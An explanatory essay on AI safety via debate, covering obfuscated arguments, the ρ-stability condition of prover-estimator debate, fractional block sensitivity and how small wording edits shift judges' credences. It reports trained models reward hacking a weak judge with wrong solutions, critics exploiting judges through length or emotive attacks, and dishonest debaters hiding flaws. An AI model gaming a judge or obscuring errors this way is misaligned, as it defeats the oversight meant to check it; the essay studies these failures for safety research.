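# What counts as a small change to an argument: stability in debate theory and edits to real text

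## Debate, judges and the idea of a small change

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training artificial intelligence on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI models argue for competing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and gives a verdict. Mathematical work on the method relies on the condition that an argument's conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its supporting claims. Researchers testing whether real judges are stable in this way have to work with text, where a small change is hard to define.

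*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules. Two debaters, both models, see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks the one who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. In the paper's example, the debaters are asked where to go on holiday, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who would never have thought of the passport can still weigh the point once a debater raises it. The whole proposal depends on the empirical assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

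Debate in this sense is a training procedure in which the judge's verdicts supply the reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the model worked alone, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model's best accuracy rose by about two percentage points. However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, and it won almost every round until the researchers capped its word count.

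Evidence on whether debate helps judges is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that reading a debate on an unfamiliar scientific or technical topic raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

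### Splitting a claim into subclaims

Many conclusions rest on more material than a judge can read, so recursive debate breaks them into parts. A debater supports a claim with several smaller claims, or subclaims, and the debate moves to one of them. That subclaim is split in the same way, and this repeats until the debate reaches something the judge can check directly.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe how a debate about a large software change might go. One debater writes the code and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The coder traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes one step that relies on an outside library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version,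 so the judge only has to look up a version number.

A medical case is easier to carry around. Suppose a debater defends the conclusion "The drug prevents heart attacks in patients like ours" before the doctors of a hospital, and offers four subclaims:

1. The trial was randomised.
2. 40 in 1,000 treated patients had a heart attack, against 60 in 1,000 untreated.
3. The difference is not chance.
4. The trial's patients resemble ours.

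An argument consists of a conclusion and the text that supports it. An opponent who doubts the fourth subclaim can direct the debate to it. The defender then has to break that subclaim down further, into claims about age, earlier illness and other medicines. The judge may then compare two average ages without reading the rest of the trial.

Debate can greatly reduce the judge's work. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below some very large number. A debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent points to that half. For a range of about a billion numbers, thirty rounds of halving lead to a single number, which the judge can test.

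### Flaws that neither side can find

The halving works only if the opponent can tell which half contains the error. The early theory assumed the opponent could, because it gave the debaters unlimited computing power. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates, many of them about physics problems, in which people played every role. It found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In this situation, called the obfuscated arguments problem, both sides know that the argument has a flaw but neither can find it.

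Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography. A quick test shows that the number is not prime. A dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factors, using the subclaims that none lies below some value X and that none lies above it. At least one subclaim must be false. To say reliably which one, the honest debater would have to be able to factor the number, which cryptographers rely on being infeasible.

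Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would fool a careful judge, since a proof about a primality test looks very different from a bare assertion about factors. They worried more about the physics questions, for which they had something close to a general method for the dishonest debater. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

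To the judge, such an argument looks much like an honest one. Both have a long chain of steps, one debater says a flaw is unlikely, the other insists there must be one somewhere, and almost any step the judge checks turns out to be correct. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and errors are independent. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 37% chance of being right. At 99.9% per step, it has a 90% chance. A judge who cannot tell 99% from 99.9% therefore cannot tell a bad argument from a good one. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an opponent who cannot choose where to look has to check every step, so recursion saves no work.

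Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify two kinds of argument: those small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, and those robust enough to be correct unless they contain many flaws. The later theory made robustness a formal requirement.

In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one debater, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to give each subclaim a probability, and no longer has to find the flaw. The prover must then choose a subclaim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Suppose one subclaim in a hundred is false and nobody knows which. The estimator gives each a 1% chance of being false, and the prover has no good way to challenge these estimates.

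This protection can hurt honest provers. If a true conclusion needs all hundred steps, the estimator can put a little doubt on each one. Each doubt is too small to be worth disputing, but together they make the conclusion seem unlikely. So the theorists require that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have only small effects on the conclusion, a condition they call ρ-stability. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) give the example that if the estimator believes each subclaim with 90% probability, the main claim should come out at, say, 95%. Several independent pieces of evidence can have this effect, because the conclusion still holds if one of them fails.

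The stability condition affects the protocol's usefulness more than its safety. The protocol rejects any unstable argument, true or false, so it cannot reward some correct answers. How many is an open question, and Brown-Cohen and Irving do not claim to have settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Barnes observed in a comment on the same post that the condition excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs every step.

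### Why experimenters turn to judges

A theorem about probabilities helps in practice only if the people or models who supply the judgements behave roughly as the theorem assumes. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, makes this point in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, where the case for debate depends on good human input as well as a solution to obfuscated arguments. Irving and Askell (2019) had already suggested in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that debate could extend the reasoning of a strong judge and magnify the biases of a weak one.

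The usual mathematical model of the judge leaves out wording. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats the human judge as an oracle, which takes a question and returns an answer that is sometimes wrong. Two wordings of the same question are separate inputs, and the model doesn't require their answers to agree. The same post asks for assumptions about humans that are "verifiable via experiment", a fair request that hasn't been met for wording. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* calls for experiments with human subjects on the effects of small perturbations, and lists this among the questions on which the institute knows of no earlier work.

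The closest study so far is about rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories, then rewrote only one side's speeches to exploit a bias, using early framing, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong, but no single technique had a statistically significant effect on its own.

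This result does not measure instability under small changes. The team kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so the sample leans towards edits that work. The long versions also added a supporting reason, which is more than a change of style, and the study had no scale for judging whether an edit was small or large. The training runs in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* have a similar limitation. In those runs, a critic learned to condemn correct mathematical solutions in harsh, emotive language, and a weak AI judge increasingly agreed with it. Presentation can evidently move judges, but nobody has measured how small a change in presentation is enough.

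### Perturbation, neighbourhood and distance

A perturbation is a change an experimenter makes to an argument, or to the probabilities of its subclaims, to see whether the verdict changes. The neighbourhood of an argument is the set of altered versions that count as close to it. A claim that a judge is stable covers every version in the neighbourhood, so it means little until someone defines that neighbourhood.

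Mathematicians usually fix it with a metric, a rule that gives every pair of items x and y a distance d(x, y), never negative, with three properties:

- d(x, y) = 0 only when x and y are identical.
- d(x, y) = d(y, x), which is symmetry.
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality: a detour through y is never shorter than the direct route.

The neighbourhood of x with radius r then contains everything at a distance of r or less. The triangle inequality limits how far a series of edits can move a text, so ten edits of size r leave it at most 10r from the original. The rule that only identical items are at distance zero suits language less well, because we might want two sentences with exactly the same meaning to have distance zero even if their words differ. A measure that allows this and keeps the other properties is a pseudometric.

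The scheme works well with images. Irving and colleagues ran their first debate experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each picture is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, or a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 255. We can define the distance between two pictures as the largest difference at any one pixel. The neighbourhood of radius 3 around a picture then contains every picture in which no pixel has changed by more than 3, and all of these look like the same digit. If the whole digit slides one pixel to the left, the distance is large even though a viewer would barely notice the change. This error is a cautious one, because the neighbourhood leaves out some harmless changes but includes no visible ones.

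Text also has metrics. One of them counts the fewest words that an editor must insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into another. It satisfies all three properties, but it is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. "The trial was not randomised" is at distance one from "The trial was randomised", while "Chance decided which patients got the drug" is at distance seven even though it says nearly the same thing as the original. In the second subclaim, changing "40" to "60" alters a single character and removes the drug's whole benefit.

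A smaller radius cannot fix this, because the smallest possible edit is one word, and one-word edits already produce reversals. An experimenter could measure distance with a computed score of similarity in meaning instead of a word count, but such scores have their own failures.

### Four edits to one argument

Each of the following edits changes one line of the argument about the drug.

| Kind of edit | Original line | Edited line |
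|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The trial was randomised. | Chance decided which patients got the drug. |
| Logically equivalent form | 40 in 1,000 treated patients had a heart attack, against 60 in 1,000 untreated. | 960 in 1,000 treated patients had no heart attack, against 940 in 1,000 untreated. |
| Omission | The trial's patients resemble ours. | (no line) |
| Change of emphasis | 40 in 1,000 treated patients had a heart attack, against 60 in 1,000 untreated. | Treated patients had a third fewer heart attacks: 40 in 1,000, against 60 in 1,000 untreated. |

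The equivalent form replaces three words, the fewest of the four edits, but 960 against 940 may strike a reader as a much smaller difference than 40 against 60. The omission removes five words and one of the four supports, which will matter to some judges, though others would have assumed the missing point anyway. The change of emphasis keeps both figures and adds only what a reader could have worked out from them. The rewording replaces the entire line, and whether it changes anything depends on what the judge thinks "randomised" implies about how the researchers ran the trial.

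An edit's size has to be measured by something other than the verdict being tested. If an edit counted as small only when it left the verdict unchanged, no small edit could ever change the verdict, and an experiment could never find an unstable judge.

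## What "small" means in the theory: probabilities of subclaims

In debate theory's definition of stability, only the probabilities of the subclaims' answers change. The subclaims stay as the debater wrote them, so theorists do not have to measure edits, and "small" refers to a number between 0 and 1. The definition belongs to one game, prover-estimator debate, and is hard to follow without knowing how that game rewards its players.

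### How the game pays the debaters

Papers on this game call the prover Alice and the estimator Bob. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debate runs like this:

1. Alice says whether the claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives each subclaim a probability, which may depend on the answers to the subclaims before it.
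4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities supplies an answer to every subclaim, and a fixed rule combines these into an answer for the claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate moves to it.

In the last round, the judge answers the current subclaim directly. Alice's payoff depends on how far Bob's probability was from that answer, and Bob's payoff is the negative of hers.

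Later rounds count for more. The designer picks a number r below 1 and multiplies the last round's gains by 1, the previous round's by r, the round before that by r², and so on. Alice also gets an opening reward, with the smallest weight, if an answer drawn from Bob's first probability matches hers.

Suppose that the conclusion of the heart drug argument and all four subclaims are true, and that the conclusion needs all four. There is only one split, so the opening payment has weight r². An honest Bob gives everything a probability of 1, so if r is 1/4, Alice collects only the opening payment of 1/16.

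Now suppose Bob lies and gives the conclusion a probability of 0, which avoids the loss of 1/16. To stay consistent, he says that exactly one of the four subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim therefore gets a probability of 0.75, and the combined answer is always false, which matches the 0 he gave the conclusion. Alice challenges the first subclaim. The judge finds it true, so she gains 1 − 0.75, or 1/4, and Bob loses four times the amount he avoided losing by lying.

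With a hundred necessary subclaims and the same r, the lie works. Bob says that exactly one subclaim is false and gives each a 99% probability of being true, and Alice earns only 0.01 by challenging the first. His probability for each subclaim is nearly right, but his probability for the conclusion is as wrong as it could be. The designer could make the lie unprofitable again by lowering r to 1/100, but an honest Alice would then earn only 1/10,000.

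### The definition, symbol by symbol

A stability condition limits how much error Bob can hide in this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published theirs in June 2025 and corrected it in a revision of July 2026. In the revised form, a rule M_D is ρ-stable at (x, y) if

P[M_D(x, y, z) ≠ M_D(x, y, t)] ≤ ρε

for every ε, and for every way of drawing z at random in which P[z_i ≠ t_i] ≤ ε for each i. The symbols mean the following:

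- x is the claim in dispute, and y = (y_1, …, y_q) is the list of q subclaims that Alice offers for it.
- t = (t_1, …, t_q) is the list of correct answers to those subclaims, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
- z = (z_1, …, z_q) is the list of answers that go into the rule, some of which may be wrong.
- M_D is the rule that turns answers to the subclaims into an answer to x, for example "true if more than half of the subclaims are true".
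- ε is the largest chance that any one subclaim's answer is wrong.
- ρ is the factor by which this error can grow on its way to the conclusion.

If ρ is 4 and each subclaim's answer is wrong at most 5% of the time, the conclusion is wrong at most 20% of the time.

The wording of the argument is in x and y, which are the same on both sides of the inequality, so only z varies. If an experimenter rewords a subclaim, y changes. The definition doesn't compare the old y with the new one, or cover how wording alters a reader's credences.

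The answers also vary around the true ones, so the same rule can be stable for one list of subclaims and unstable for another, depending on which subclaims are true. Computing an argument's stability therefore requires knowing or assuming the true answers.

The definition also doesn't include a reader. M_D is a rule that both debaters know in advance, but a doctor who reads four lines about a drug trial might not combine them by any fixed rule.

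### Honest arguments need stability and dishonest ones do not

The theory has two guarantees, completeness and soundness, and only completeness depends on stability. Completeness means that an honest Alice can do well whatever Bob does. Soundness means that a dishonest Alice does badly against a Bob who plays properly.

In the completeness proof, r is 1/ρ, and with d levels of splitting an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Bob can lie for several rounds, but eventually he either starts telling the truth or the judge contradicts him. The reward in that round outweighs all of Alice's earlier losses. Under stability, a large lie about a claim requires a fairly large lie about at least one of its subclaims, so Alice always has something worth challenging.

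Alice must also know the correct answers to her own subclaims. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving explained that this has to be a separate requirement because one could otherwise re-encode any problem algebraically and get plenty of independent evidence, and therefore stability, through "silly things".

The soundness proof fixes a strategy for Alice and plays her against herself many times to build a Bob who beats her. This Bob gives probabilities that Alice cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth. She may know her argument has a flaw, but she cannot predict the direction of Bob's errors, so she gains almost nothing by challenging him. The proof works no matter how unstable her argument is, but it limits the number of subclaims in each split, because the computation Bob needs grows exponentially with that number.

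The UK AISI safety case sketch relies on this difference. It compares debate with an ideal procedure that would follow every branch of the argument and consult a judge at the end of each one. Training can only approximate that procedure, so the sketch has to assume that small variations in the input probabilities leave the outcome unchanged. The box for evidence for this assumption is empty, and the researchers write that they are not yet sure how to support it. They see the gap mainly as a threat to usefulness.

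All of this describes debaters who play well, which training may not produce. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran controlled experiments on prover-estimator games and found that the agents settled into degenerate strategies. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, and others stopped conveying useful information.

### Errors that strike together

The June 2025 definition limited the conditional probability that Bob is wrong about each subclaim, given the answers to all the earlier ones. The revision limits only the marginal probability, which is the overall chance that a particular answer is wrong. The older version also required ρ to be below 1, so a conclusion had to be more certain than its subclaims. Its main theorem used ρ = 1/2, which matches the example Brown-Cohen and Irving gave at the time, where each subclaim has 90% certainty and the conclusion has 95%, so the error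 halves from 10% to 5%.

The older definition limited changes in conditional probabilities, so it gave no protection against Bob's lie about the hundred subclaims. Each subclaim has a 1% chance of being false, so every marginal probability is off by only 0.01. But if the first 99 answers come out true, Bob is certain that the last is false. This conditional probability is off by 1, so the older definition counted the lie as a large change. In the revised proof, Alice computes the marginal probability of each subclaim and challenges the subclaim whose probability is furthest from the truth. The definition therefore has to cover every lie that keeps the marginal errors small.

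Suppose a review covers 60 studies of a drug, 40 of which really are favourable. The rule is that the drug works if more than half are favourable, and ε is 0.05. Ten favourable studies would have to switch to overturn the conclusion, since 30 out of 60 is not more than half.

Under the conditional limit, the most damage Bob can do is to give each of the 40 favourable studies an independent 5% chance of flipping. On average two flip, and ten or more flip about 2 times in 100,000. Under the marginal limit he can do more damage by flipping ten of the 40, chosen at random, with probability 0.2 and changing nothing otherwise. Each study then flips with probability 0.2 × 10/40 = 0.05, which is within the limit, but the conclusion falls 20% of the time. This is four times ε, so ρ = 4.

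The correction also means that ρ can never be below 1, unless the subclaims make no difference to the outcome. If some set of wrong answers would overturn a conclusion, Bob can make that whole set wrong together with probability ε, which makes the conclusion wrong with probability ε too. We can no longer count on an argument being more reliable than its parts, and the example with 90% and 95% does not satisfy the revised definition.

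### Fractional block sensitivity

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the smallest ρ for which a rule is stable equals its fractional block sensitivity at the true answers. This quantity comes from the study of Boolean functions, which take a string of 0s and 1s and return 0 or 1. In *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2016), Kulkarni and Tal credit it to Tal and, independently, to Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan. Fractional block sensitivity equals randomised certificate complexity up to a constant factor. The latter concerns how many bits of an input a randomised checker has to read to verify the function's value.

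A block B is a set of subclaims. It is sensitive if flipping the answers to all of them at once, while the rest stay correct, overturns the conclusion. Give every sensitive block a weight w_B. Fractional block sensitivity is the answer to this linear program:

- Maximise the sum of w_B over all sensitive blocks B.
- Every w_B must be at least 0.
- For each subclaim i, the weights of the blocks that contain i must add up to at most 1.

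*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes this as a packing problem. The blocks containing any given subclaim can have a total weight of at most 1, and the aim is to make the total weight of all the blocks as large as possible. The weights also describe a way for Bob to lie. If he makes all the answers in a block B wrong together with probability ε × w_B, each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, and the conclusion is wrong with probability ε times the total weight.

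A second calculation confirms that a set of weights has the highest possible total. It assigns each subclaim i a number c_i of at least 0, chosen so that the numbers within every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The sum of all the c_i is never less than the total weight, and the lowest possible sum equals the highest possible total weight. So if a set of weights and a set of c_i have the same total, that total is the highest possible total weight.

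In the first example, a conclusion holds only if all q of its subclaims are true (the rule logicians call AND), and all of them are. Each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself, so the q blocks can each have weight 1, for a total of q. A cost of 1 per subclaim also adds up to q, so the sensitivity is q.

Under the rule OR, one true subclaim is enough to make the conclusion true, so a block can overturn a true conclusion only if it contains every true subclaim. All the sensitive blocks therefore share at least one subclaim. The weights of blocks that share a subclaim can add up to at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1.

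In the review of 60 studies, a sensitive block must contain at least ten of the 40 favourable ones. Dividing the 40 into four groups of ten and giving each group a weight of 1 makes a total of 4. Giving each favourable study a weight of 1/10 also makes a total of 4.

The same method gives the other values in this table.

| Rule for the conclusion | Correct answers | Fractional block sensitivity |
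|---|---|---|
| All q subclaims must be true (AND) | All true | q |
| All q subclaims must be true (AND) | At least one false | 1 |
| One true subclaim is enough (OR) | At least one true | 1 |
| One true subclaim is enough (OR) | All false | q |
| More than half must be true | 31 of 60 true | 31 |
| More than half must be true | 40 of 60 true | 4 |
| More than half must be true | 60 of 60 true | 2 |

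If the drug argument needs all four of its lines, it is exactly as sensitive as a review in which two-thirds of 60 studies agree. A review with 31 favourable studies out of 60 is as sensitive as a proof with 31 steps. Even a unanimous review has a sensitivity of 2, because errors could affect either half of the studies without affecting the other half.

These calculations assume that the conclusion is either true or false, but a judge in an experiment may report a probability. *Separating QMA from the QCMA Hierarchy via a Switching Lemma for Polynomials* (2026) gives a version for functions that can take any value between 0 and 1, in which each block counts in proportion to how far flipping it moves the value. If a judge's verdict were the share of studies that are favourable, flipping k of the 60 answers would move it by at most k/60, and the sensitivity would be 1. A judge who gives graded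 verdicts could therefore be much more stable than one who turns the same evidence into a yes or no.

### Arguments that need every step

Barnes objected that the June 2025 version of the condition excludes any argument that needs every step, and she was right about that version. If a conclusion needs just two subclaims, and each is wrong with probability ε, independently of the other, then the conclusion is wrong with probability almost 2ε. The definition with ρ = 1/2 allowed only ε/2.

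The revision allows larger values of ρ, so an AND of q true subclaims is now stable with ρ = q. But the reward an honest Alice can count on shrinks as the argument gets longer. Suppose a proof splits into ten necessary subclaims, each of these into ten more, and each of those into ten again. The proof has 1,000 elementary steps, and Alice can count on a reward of only 1/10⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If the proof had a single error, a judge who checked one step at random would find it 1 time in 1,000. Debate is therefore no better than random checking here, and for long proofs Barnes's objection still holds in practice.

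Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that this drawback is unavoidable as long as a protocol treats human judgements as a black box, which it can query but not inspect. In their protocol, Alice splits the claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob then either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim to debate further.

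The main example is a claim that holds if most published papers support it. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers as supportive. If Bob picks at random from the papers she calls supportive, he hits a misreported one with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4. If she instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error would overturn it. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, and the rules let him win by pointing this out.

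The values c_i extend this to any rule. Bob picks subclaim i with probability c_i/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she has answered wrongly form a sensitive block, so their c_i add up to at least 1 and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Both debaters can work out the sensitivity during the debate because it depends on the answers Alice alleges, whereas ρ-stability depends on the true answers.

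Over d levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With 99 papers at each of three levels, the full tree has 970,299 endpoints, while ρ^d is 64 if two-thirds of the papers agree each time. Li and colleagues prove that any black-box protocol needs on the order of ρ^d human judgements to find the flaw. Their guarantee also holds for each individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only on average.

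### Evidence with a common source

An honest debater does best with an argument that has more evidence than it needs. The June 2025 version described how to make one by collecting many independent pieces of evidence for each judgement and taking a majority vote. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that the protocol cannot check whether the evidence is independent. If it is not, the vote may give the wrong answer, so a debate that uses this method needs independent evidence to be safe as well as useful.

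A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, works out what happens when pieces of evidence are not independent. If they all share a blind spot that makes them wrong together with probability ε, each piece still has an error rate of ε, so checking them one at a time reveals nothing unusual. The majority is also wrong with probability ε, however many pieces there are. Weaker correlations also limit how much additional evidence helps. If the errors of any two pieces have a correlation of c, then n pieces are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. With c = 0.01, that number never exceeds 100.

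Subclaims can easily share a source of error. In the drug argument, the counts of heart attacks and the claim that the difference is not chance both rely on the same trial records, so a clerk's mistake could make both wrong. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes ten research papers that each suggest an AI system is safe but all assume the same theory of how such systems behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten fail. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues expect AI-written research to be especially prone to shared errors, because the systems that produce it have the same weights and training data. They also argue that existing oversight protocols have no satisfactory way to combine correlated evidence.

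### Errors counted over questions

In UK AISI's post on systematic human errors, Irving uses ε differently, assuming that the judge is wrong on at most an ε-fraction of questions drawn from a distribution μ, which specifies how often each question comes up. A judge could meet this condition with ε = 0.001 and still always be wrong about whether a trial's patients resemble a hospital's own, if such questions are rare enough. Under ρ-stability, ε limits the error on every subclaim of the argument at hand.

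Irving's ε measures the size of a set of questions. It gives no distance between questions, or between two wordings of the same question.

To make debate robust to such errors, Irving lets Bob choose a set of questions with total probability at most ε under μ and replace the judge's answers to them with any others. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every such replacement. μ could describe the questions people normally meet, or the questions that trained debaters end up putting to the judge. The choice matters because debaters might steer towards strange questions that are rare in ordinary life, and a judge with a good everyday record could then be wrong most of the time.

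Wei Dai asked in a comment how anyone could choose ε or verify it by experiment, since many of the questions have no known answers to compare with the judge's. He also doubted that a small ε would protect any particular argument. For example, if μ covers every possible computer program, the answers relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of the total, and Bob could replace them all.

Irving offered two ways to set ε. If a larger team with more time and expertise can produce better answers, researchers can compare the judge's answers with the team's. They also need to know μ, which he said is hard. Otherwise, they can raise ε until debate stops making progress on the work they want done, then lower it a little. The second method finds the largest error rate at which debate still makes progress on that work, but it gives no evidence about how often judges are wrong.

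## From an edit in the text to a change in probabilities

ρ-stability concerns errors in the probabilities of subclaims, but an experimenter who tests a judge changes words. Connecting the two requires an assumption about how a reader turns words into probabilities.

### The reading map

Suppose a judge reads a text a and forms credences c(a) = (c_1(a), …, c_q(a)) in its q subclaims. (From here on, c stands for credence, not for the costs in the sensitivity calculation.) The reading map takes a to c(a). The judge then uses a fixed rule to combine the credences into a verdict, the probability that the conclusion is true.

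To connect an edit with ρ-stability, we have to assume something about the reading map. The simplest assumption is that a small edit moves each credence only a little. For an edited text a′,

|c_i(a′) − c_i(a)| ≤ K × d(a, a′) for every subclaim i,

where d is a distance between texts and K is the most that a credence can move per unit of distance. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition.

The derivation below is original here and does not come from the debate literature.

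1. A judge with credence c_i(a) in a true subclaim gives the wrong answer a probability of 1 − c_i(a). If the subclaim is false, that probability is c_i(a). Let ε be the largest of these errors for text a.
2. The edit adds at most K × d to each error, so the largest error for a′ is at most ε + Kd.
3. If the judge's rule is ρ-stable, the verdict on a lies within ρε of the correct answer, and the verdict on a′ lies within ρ(ε + Kd) of it.

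Both limits apply to the verdict's distance from the truth, but an experimenter usually wants to know how far the verdict moved from the first reading. Because the correct answer is 0 or 1, both verdicts lie on the same side of it and can differ by at most ρ(ε + Kd). As the edit shrinks to nothing, this limit falls to ρε, not zero. ρ-stability therefore does not rule out a large swing after a trivial edit if the judge started far from the truth.

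We can also limit how far the verdict moves from the first reading if the judge treats errors in different subclaims as independent. It moves by no more than the sum of the changes in the credences, which is at most qKd. This follows if we draw the answers for both texts using the same random numbers. The two answers to subclaim i then differ with a probability equal to the change in the credence for that subclaim, and if no answers differ, the conclusion is the same. This limit holds for any rule, and an experimenter can apply it without knowing the true answers.

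### The drug argument before and after an edit

Suppose that all four subclaims about the heart drug are true and that the conclusion needs all of them, so ρ = 4. A doctor reads the argument and has these credences:

- 0.97 that the trial was randomised
- 0.95 that the counts of heart attacks are right
- 0.96 that the difference is not chance
- 0.90 that the trial's patients resemble the hospital's own

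If errors are independent, the doctor's verdict is the product of the credences, 0.80. If no two errors can occur together, their probabilities add up to 0.22 and the verdict is 0.78, the lowest these credences allow.

An editor now adds one word to the last line, making it "The trial's patients broadly resemble ours", and the doctor's credence in that line drops to 0.80.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
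|---|---|---|
| Verdict if errors are independent | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Lowest verdict these credences allow | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Lowest verdict under the general bound ρε | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The general bound is loose because it treats every subclaim as if it had the largest error. After the edit, it adds four errors of 0.20 to get 0.80, although three of the doctor's errors are 0.05 or less. A tighter bound multiplies each subclaim's error by its weight in the calculation of fractional block sensitivity, then adds the results. This bound holds because the weights within any sensitive block add up to at least 1. Here every weight is 1, so the tighter bound on the error is 0.22 before the edit and 0.32 after it, which matches the middle row of the table.

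### How large K is

K has to cover the worst edit at each distance. If d counts words, "The trial was not randomised" is at distance one from the original, and it might take the doctor's credence from 0.97 to 0.03. K is then at least 0.94, and with ρ = 4 the bound on the error exceeds 1 after a single changed word, so it excludes nothing. The derivation is useful only if d places edits that reverse a statement's meaning far from the original.

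*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) gives some evidence on how wording affects credences. Jhang gave language models everyday situations, each with a hypothesis, and asked for the hypothesis's probability before and after adding a sentence that made it more or less likely. Jhang introduced that sentence either as something "you learned" or as something "someone said". In 13 of 15 model configurations, "you learned" moved the probability further in the expected direction than "someone said", by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points on average.

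These figures are averages, so they give only a lower bound on K. The edit also may not have been harmless, because a careful reader should give hearsay less weight.

Jhang's work also suggests how K can be underestimated. When models give a single direct estimate, it is often at the very end of the scale. An estimate that is already 100% cannot rise after a supporting sentence is added, so the model looks stable even if the sentence would otherwise have raised its estimate. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead, the share of such extreme answers fell in every configuration, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points.

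### Four ways the step can break

An edit can change which subclaims an argument contains. Suppose an editor merges two lines of the drug argument into "The drug significantly cut heart attacks, from 60 in 1,000 to 40". A reader of the original has four credences and a reader of the new version has three, so the experimenter can't pair them all up and subtract. Deleting the line about the trial's patients causes the same problem. The experimenter could ask everyone about all four original subclaims, but asking whether the patients are alike would remind readers of the deleted line.

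An edit to one line can also change many credences. If the argument opens with "The trial was brilliantly randomised", the doctor may suspect a sales pitch and lower all four original credences by 0.10. The verdict under independence then falls to 0.51, compared with 0.71 when only the last credence drops by 0.10. The condition with K still holds because it limits each credence separately, but an experimenter who asked only about the edited line would miss most of the effect.

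With the lowered credences, the verdict's probability can also be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.80. It can reach 0.80 if all the doubt comes from one worry, such as that the author invented the trial, because the errors then coincide, and it can fall to 0.38 if the errors never coincide.

Wording may change how a reader weighs the subclaims without changing any of their credences. If "Incidentally" is added before the last line, the doctor may stop treating the resemblance between patients as necessary. The verdict then rises from 0.80 to 0.88, the product of the other three credences.

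Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, found that language models' advice can change when the same probability is worded differently. They gave seven models 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. One version of a prompt might mention a 60% chance of a good outcome and the other a 40% chance of not getting it. The advice (yes, no or uncertain) differed between the two versions in 32.4% of comparisons, and differed much less when the team repeated the same version. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.63% of comparisons switched between yes and no. An experimenter who counted only full reversals would therefore have considered these models stable.

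The models may have given the same probability different weights, reacted to the wording without using the probability much, or formed different credences from equivalent numbers. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

The order of the evidence can also matter, although reordering neither adds nor removes subclaims. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) reports that paraphrases kept a model's probabilities within a preset margin in at least 93.8% of cases, but that reordering the evidence was not harmless.

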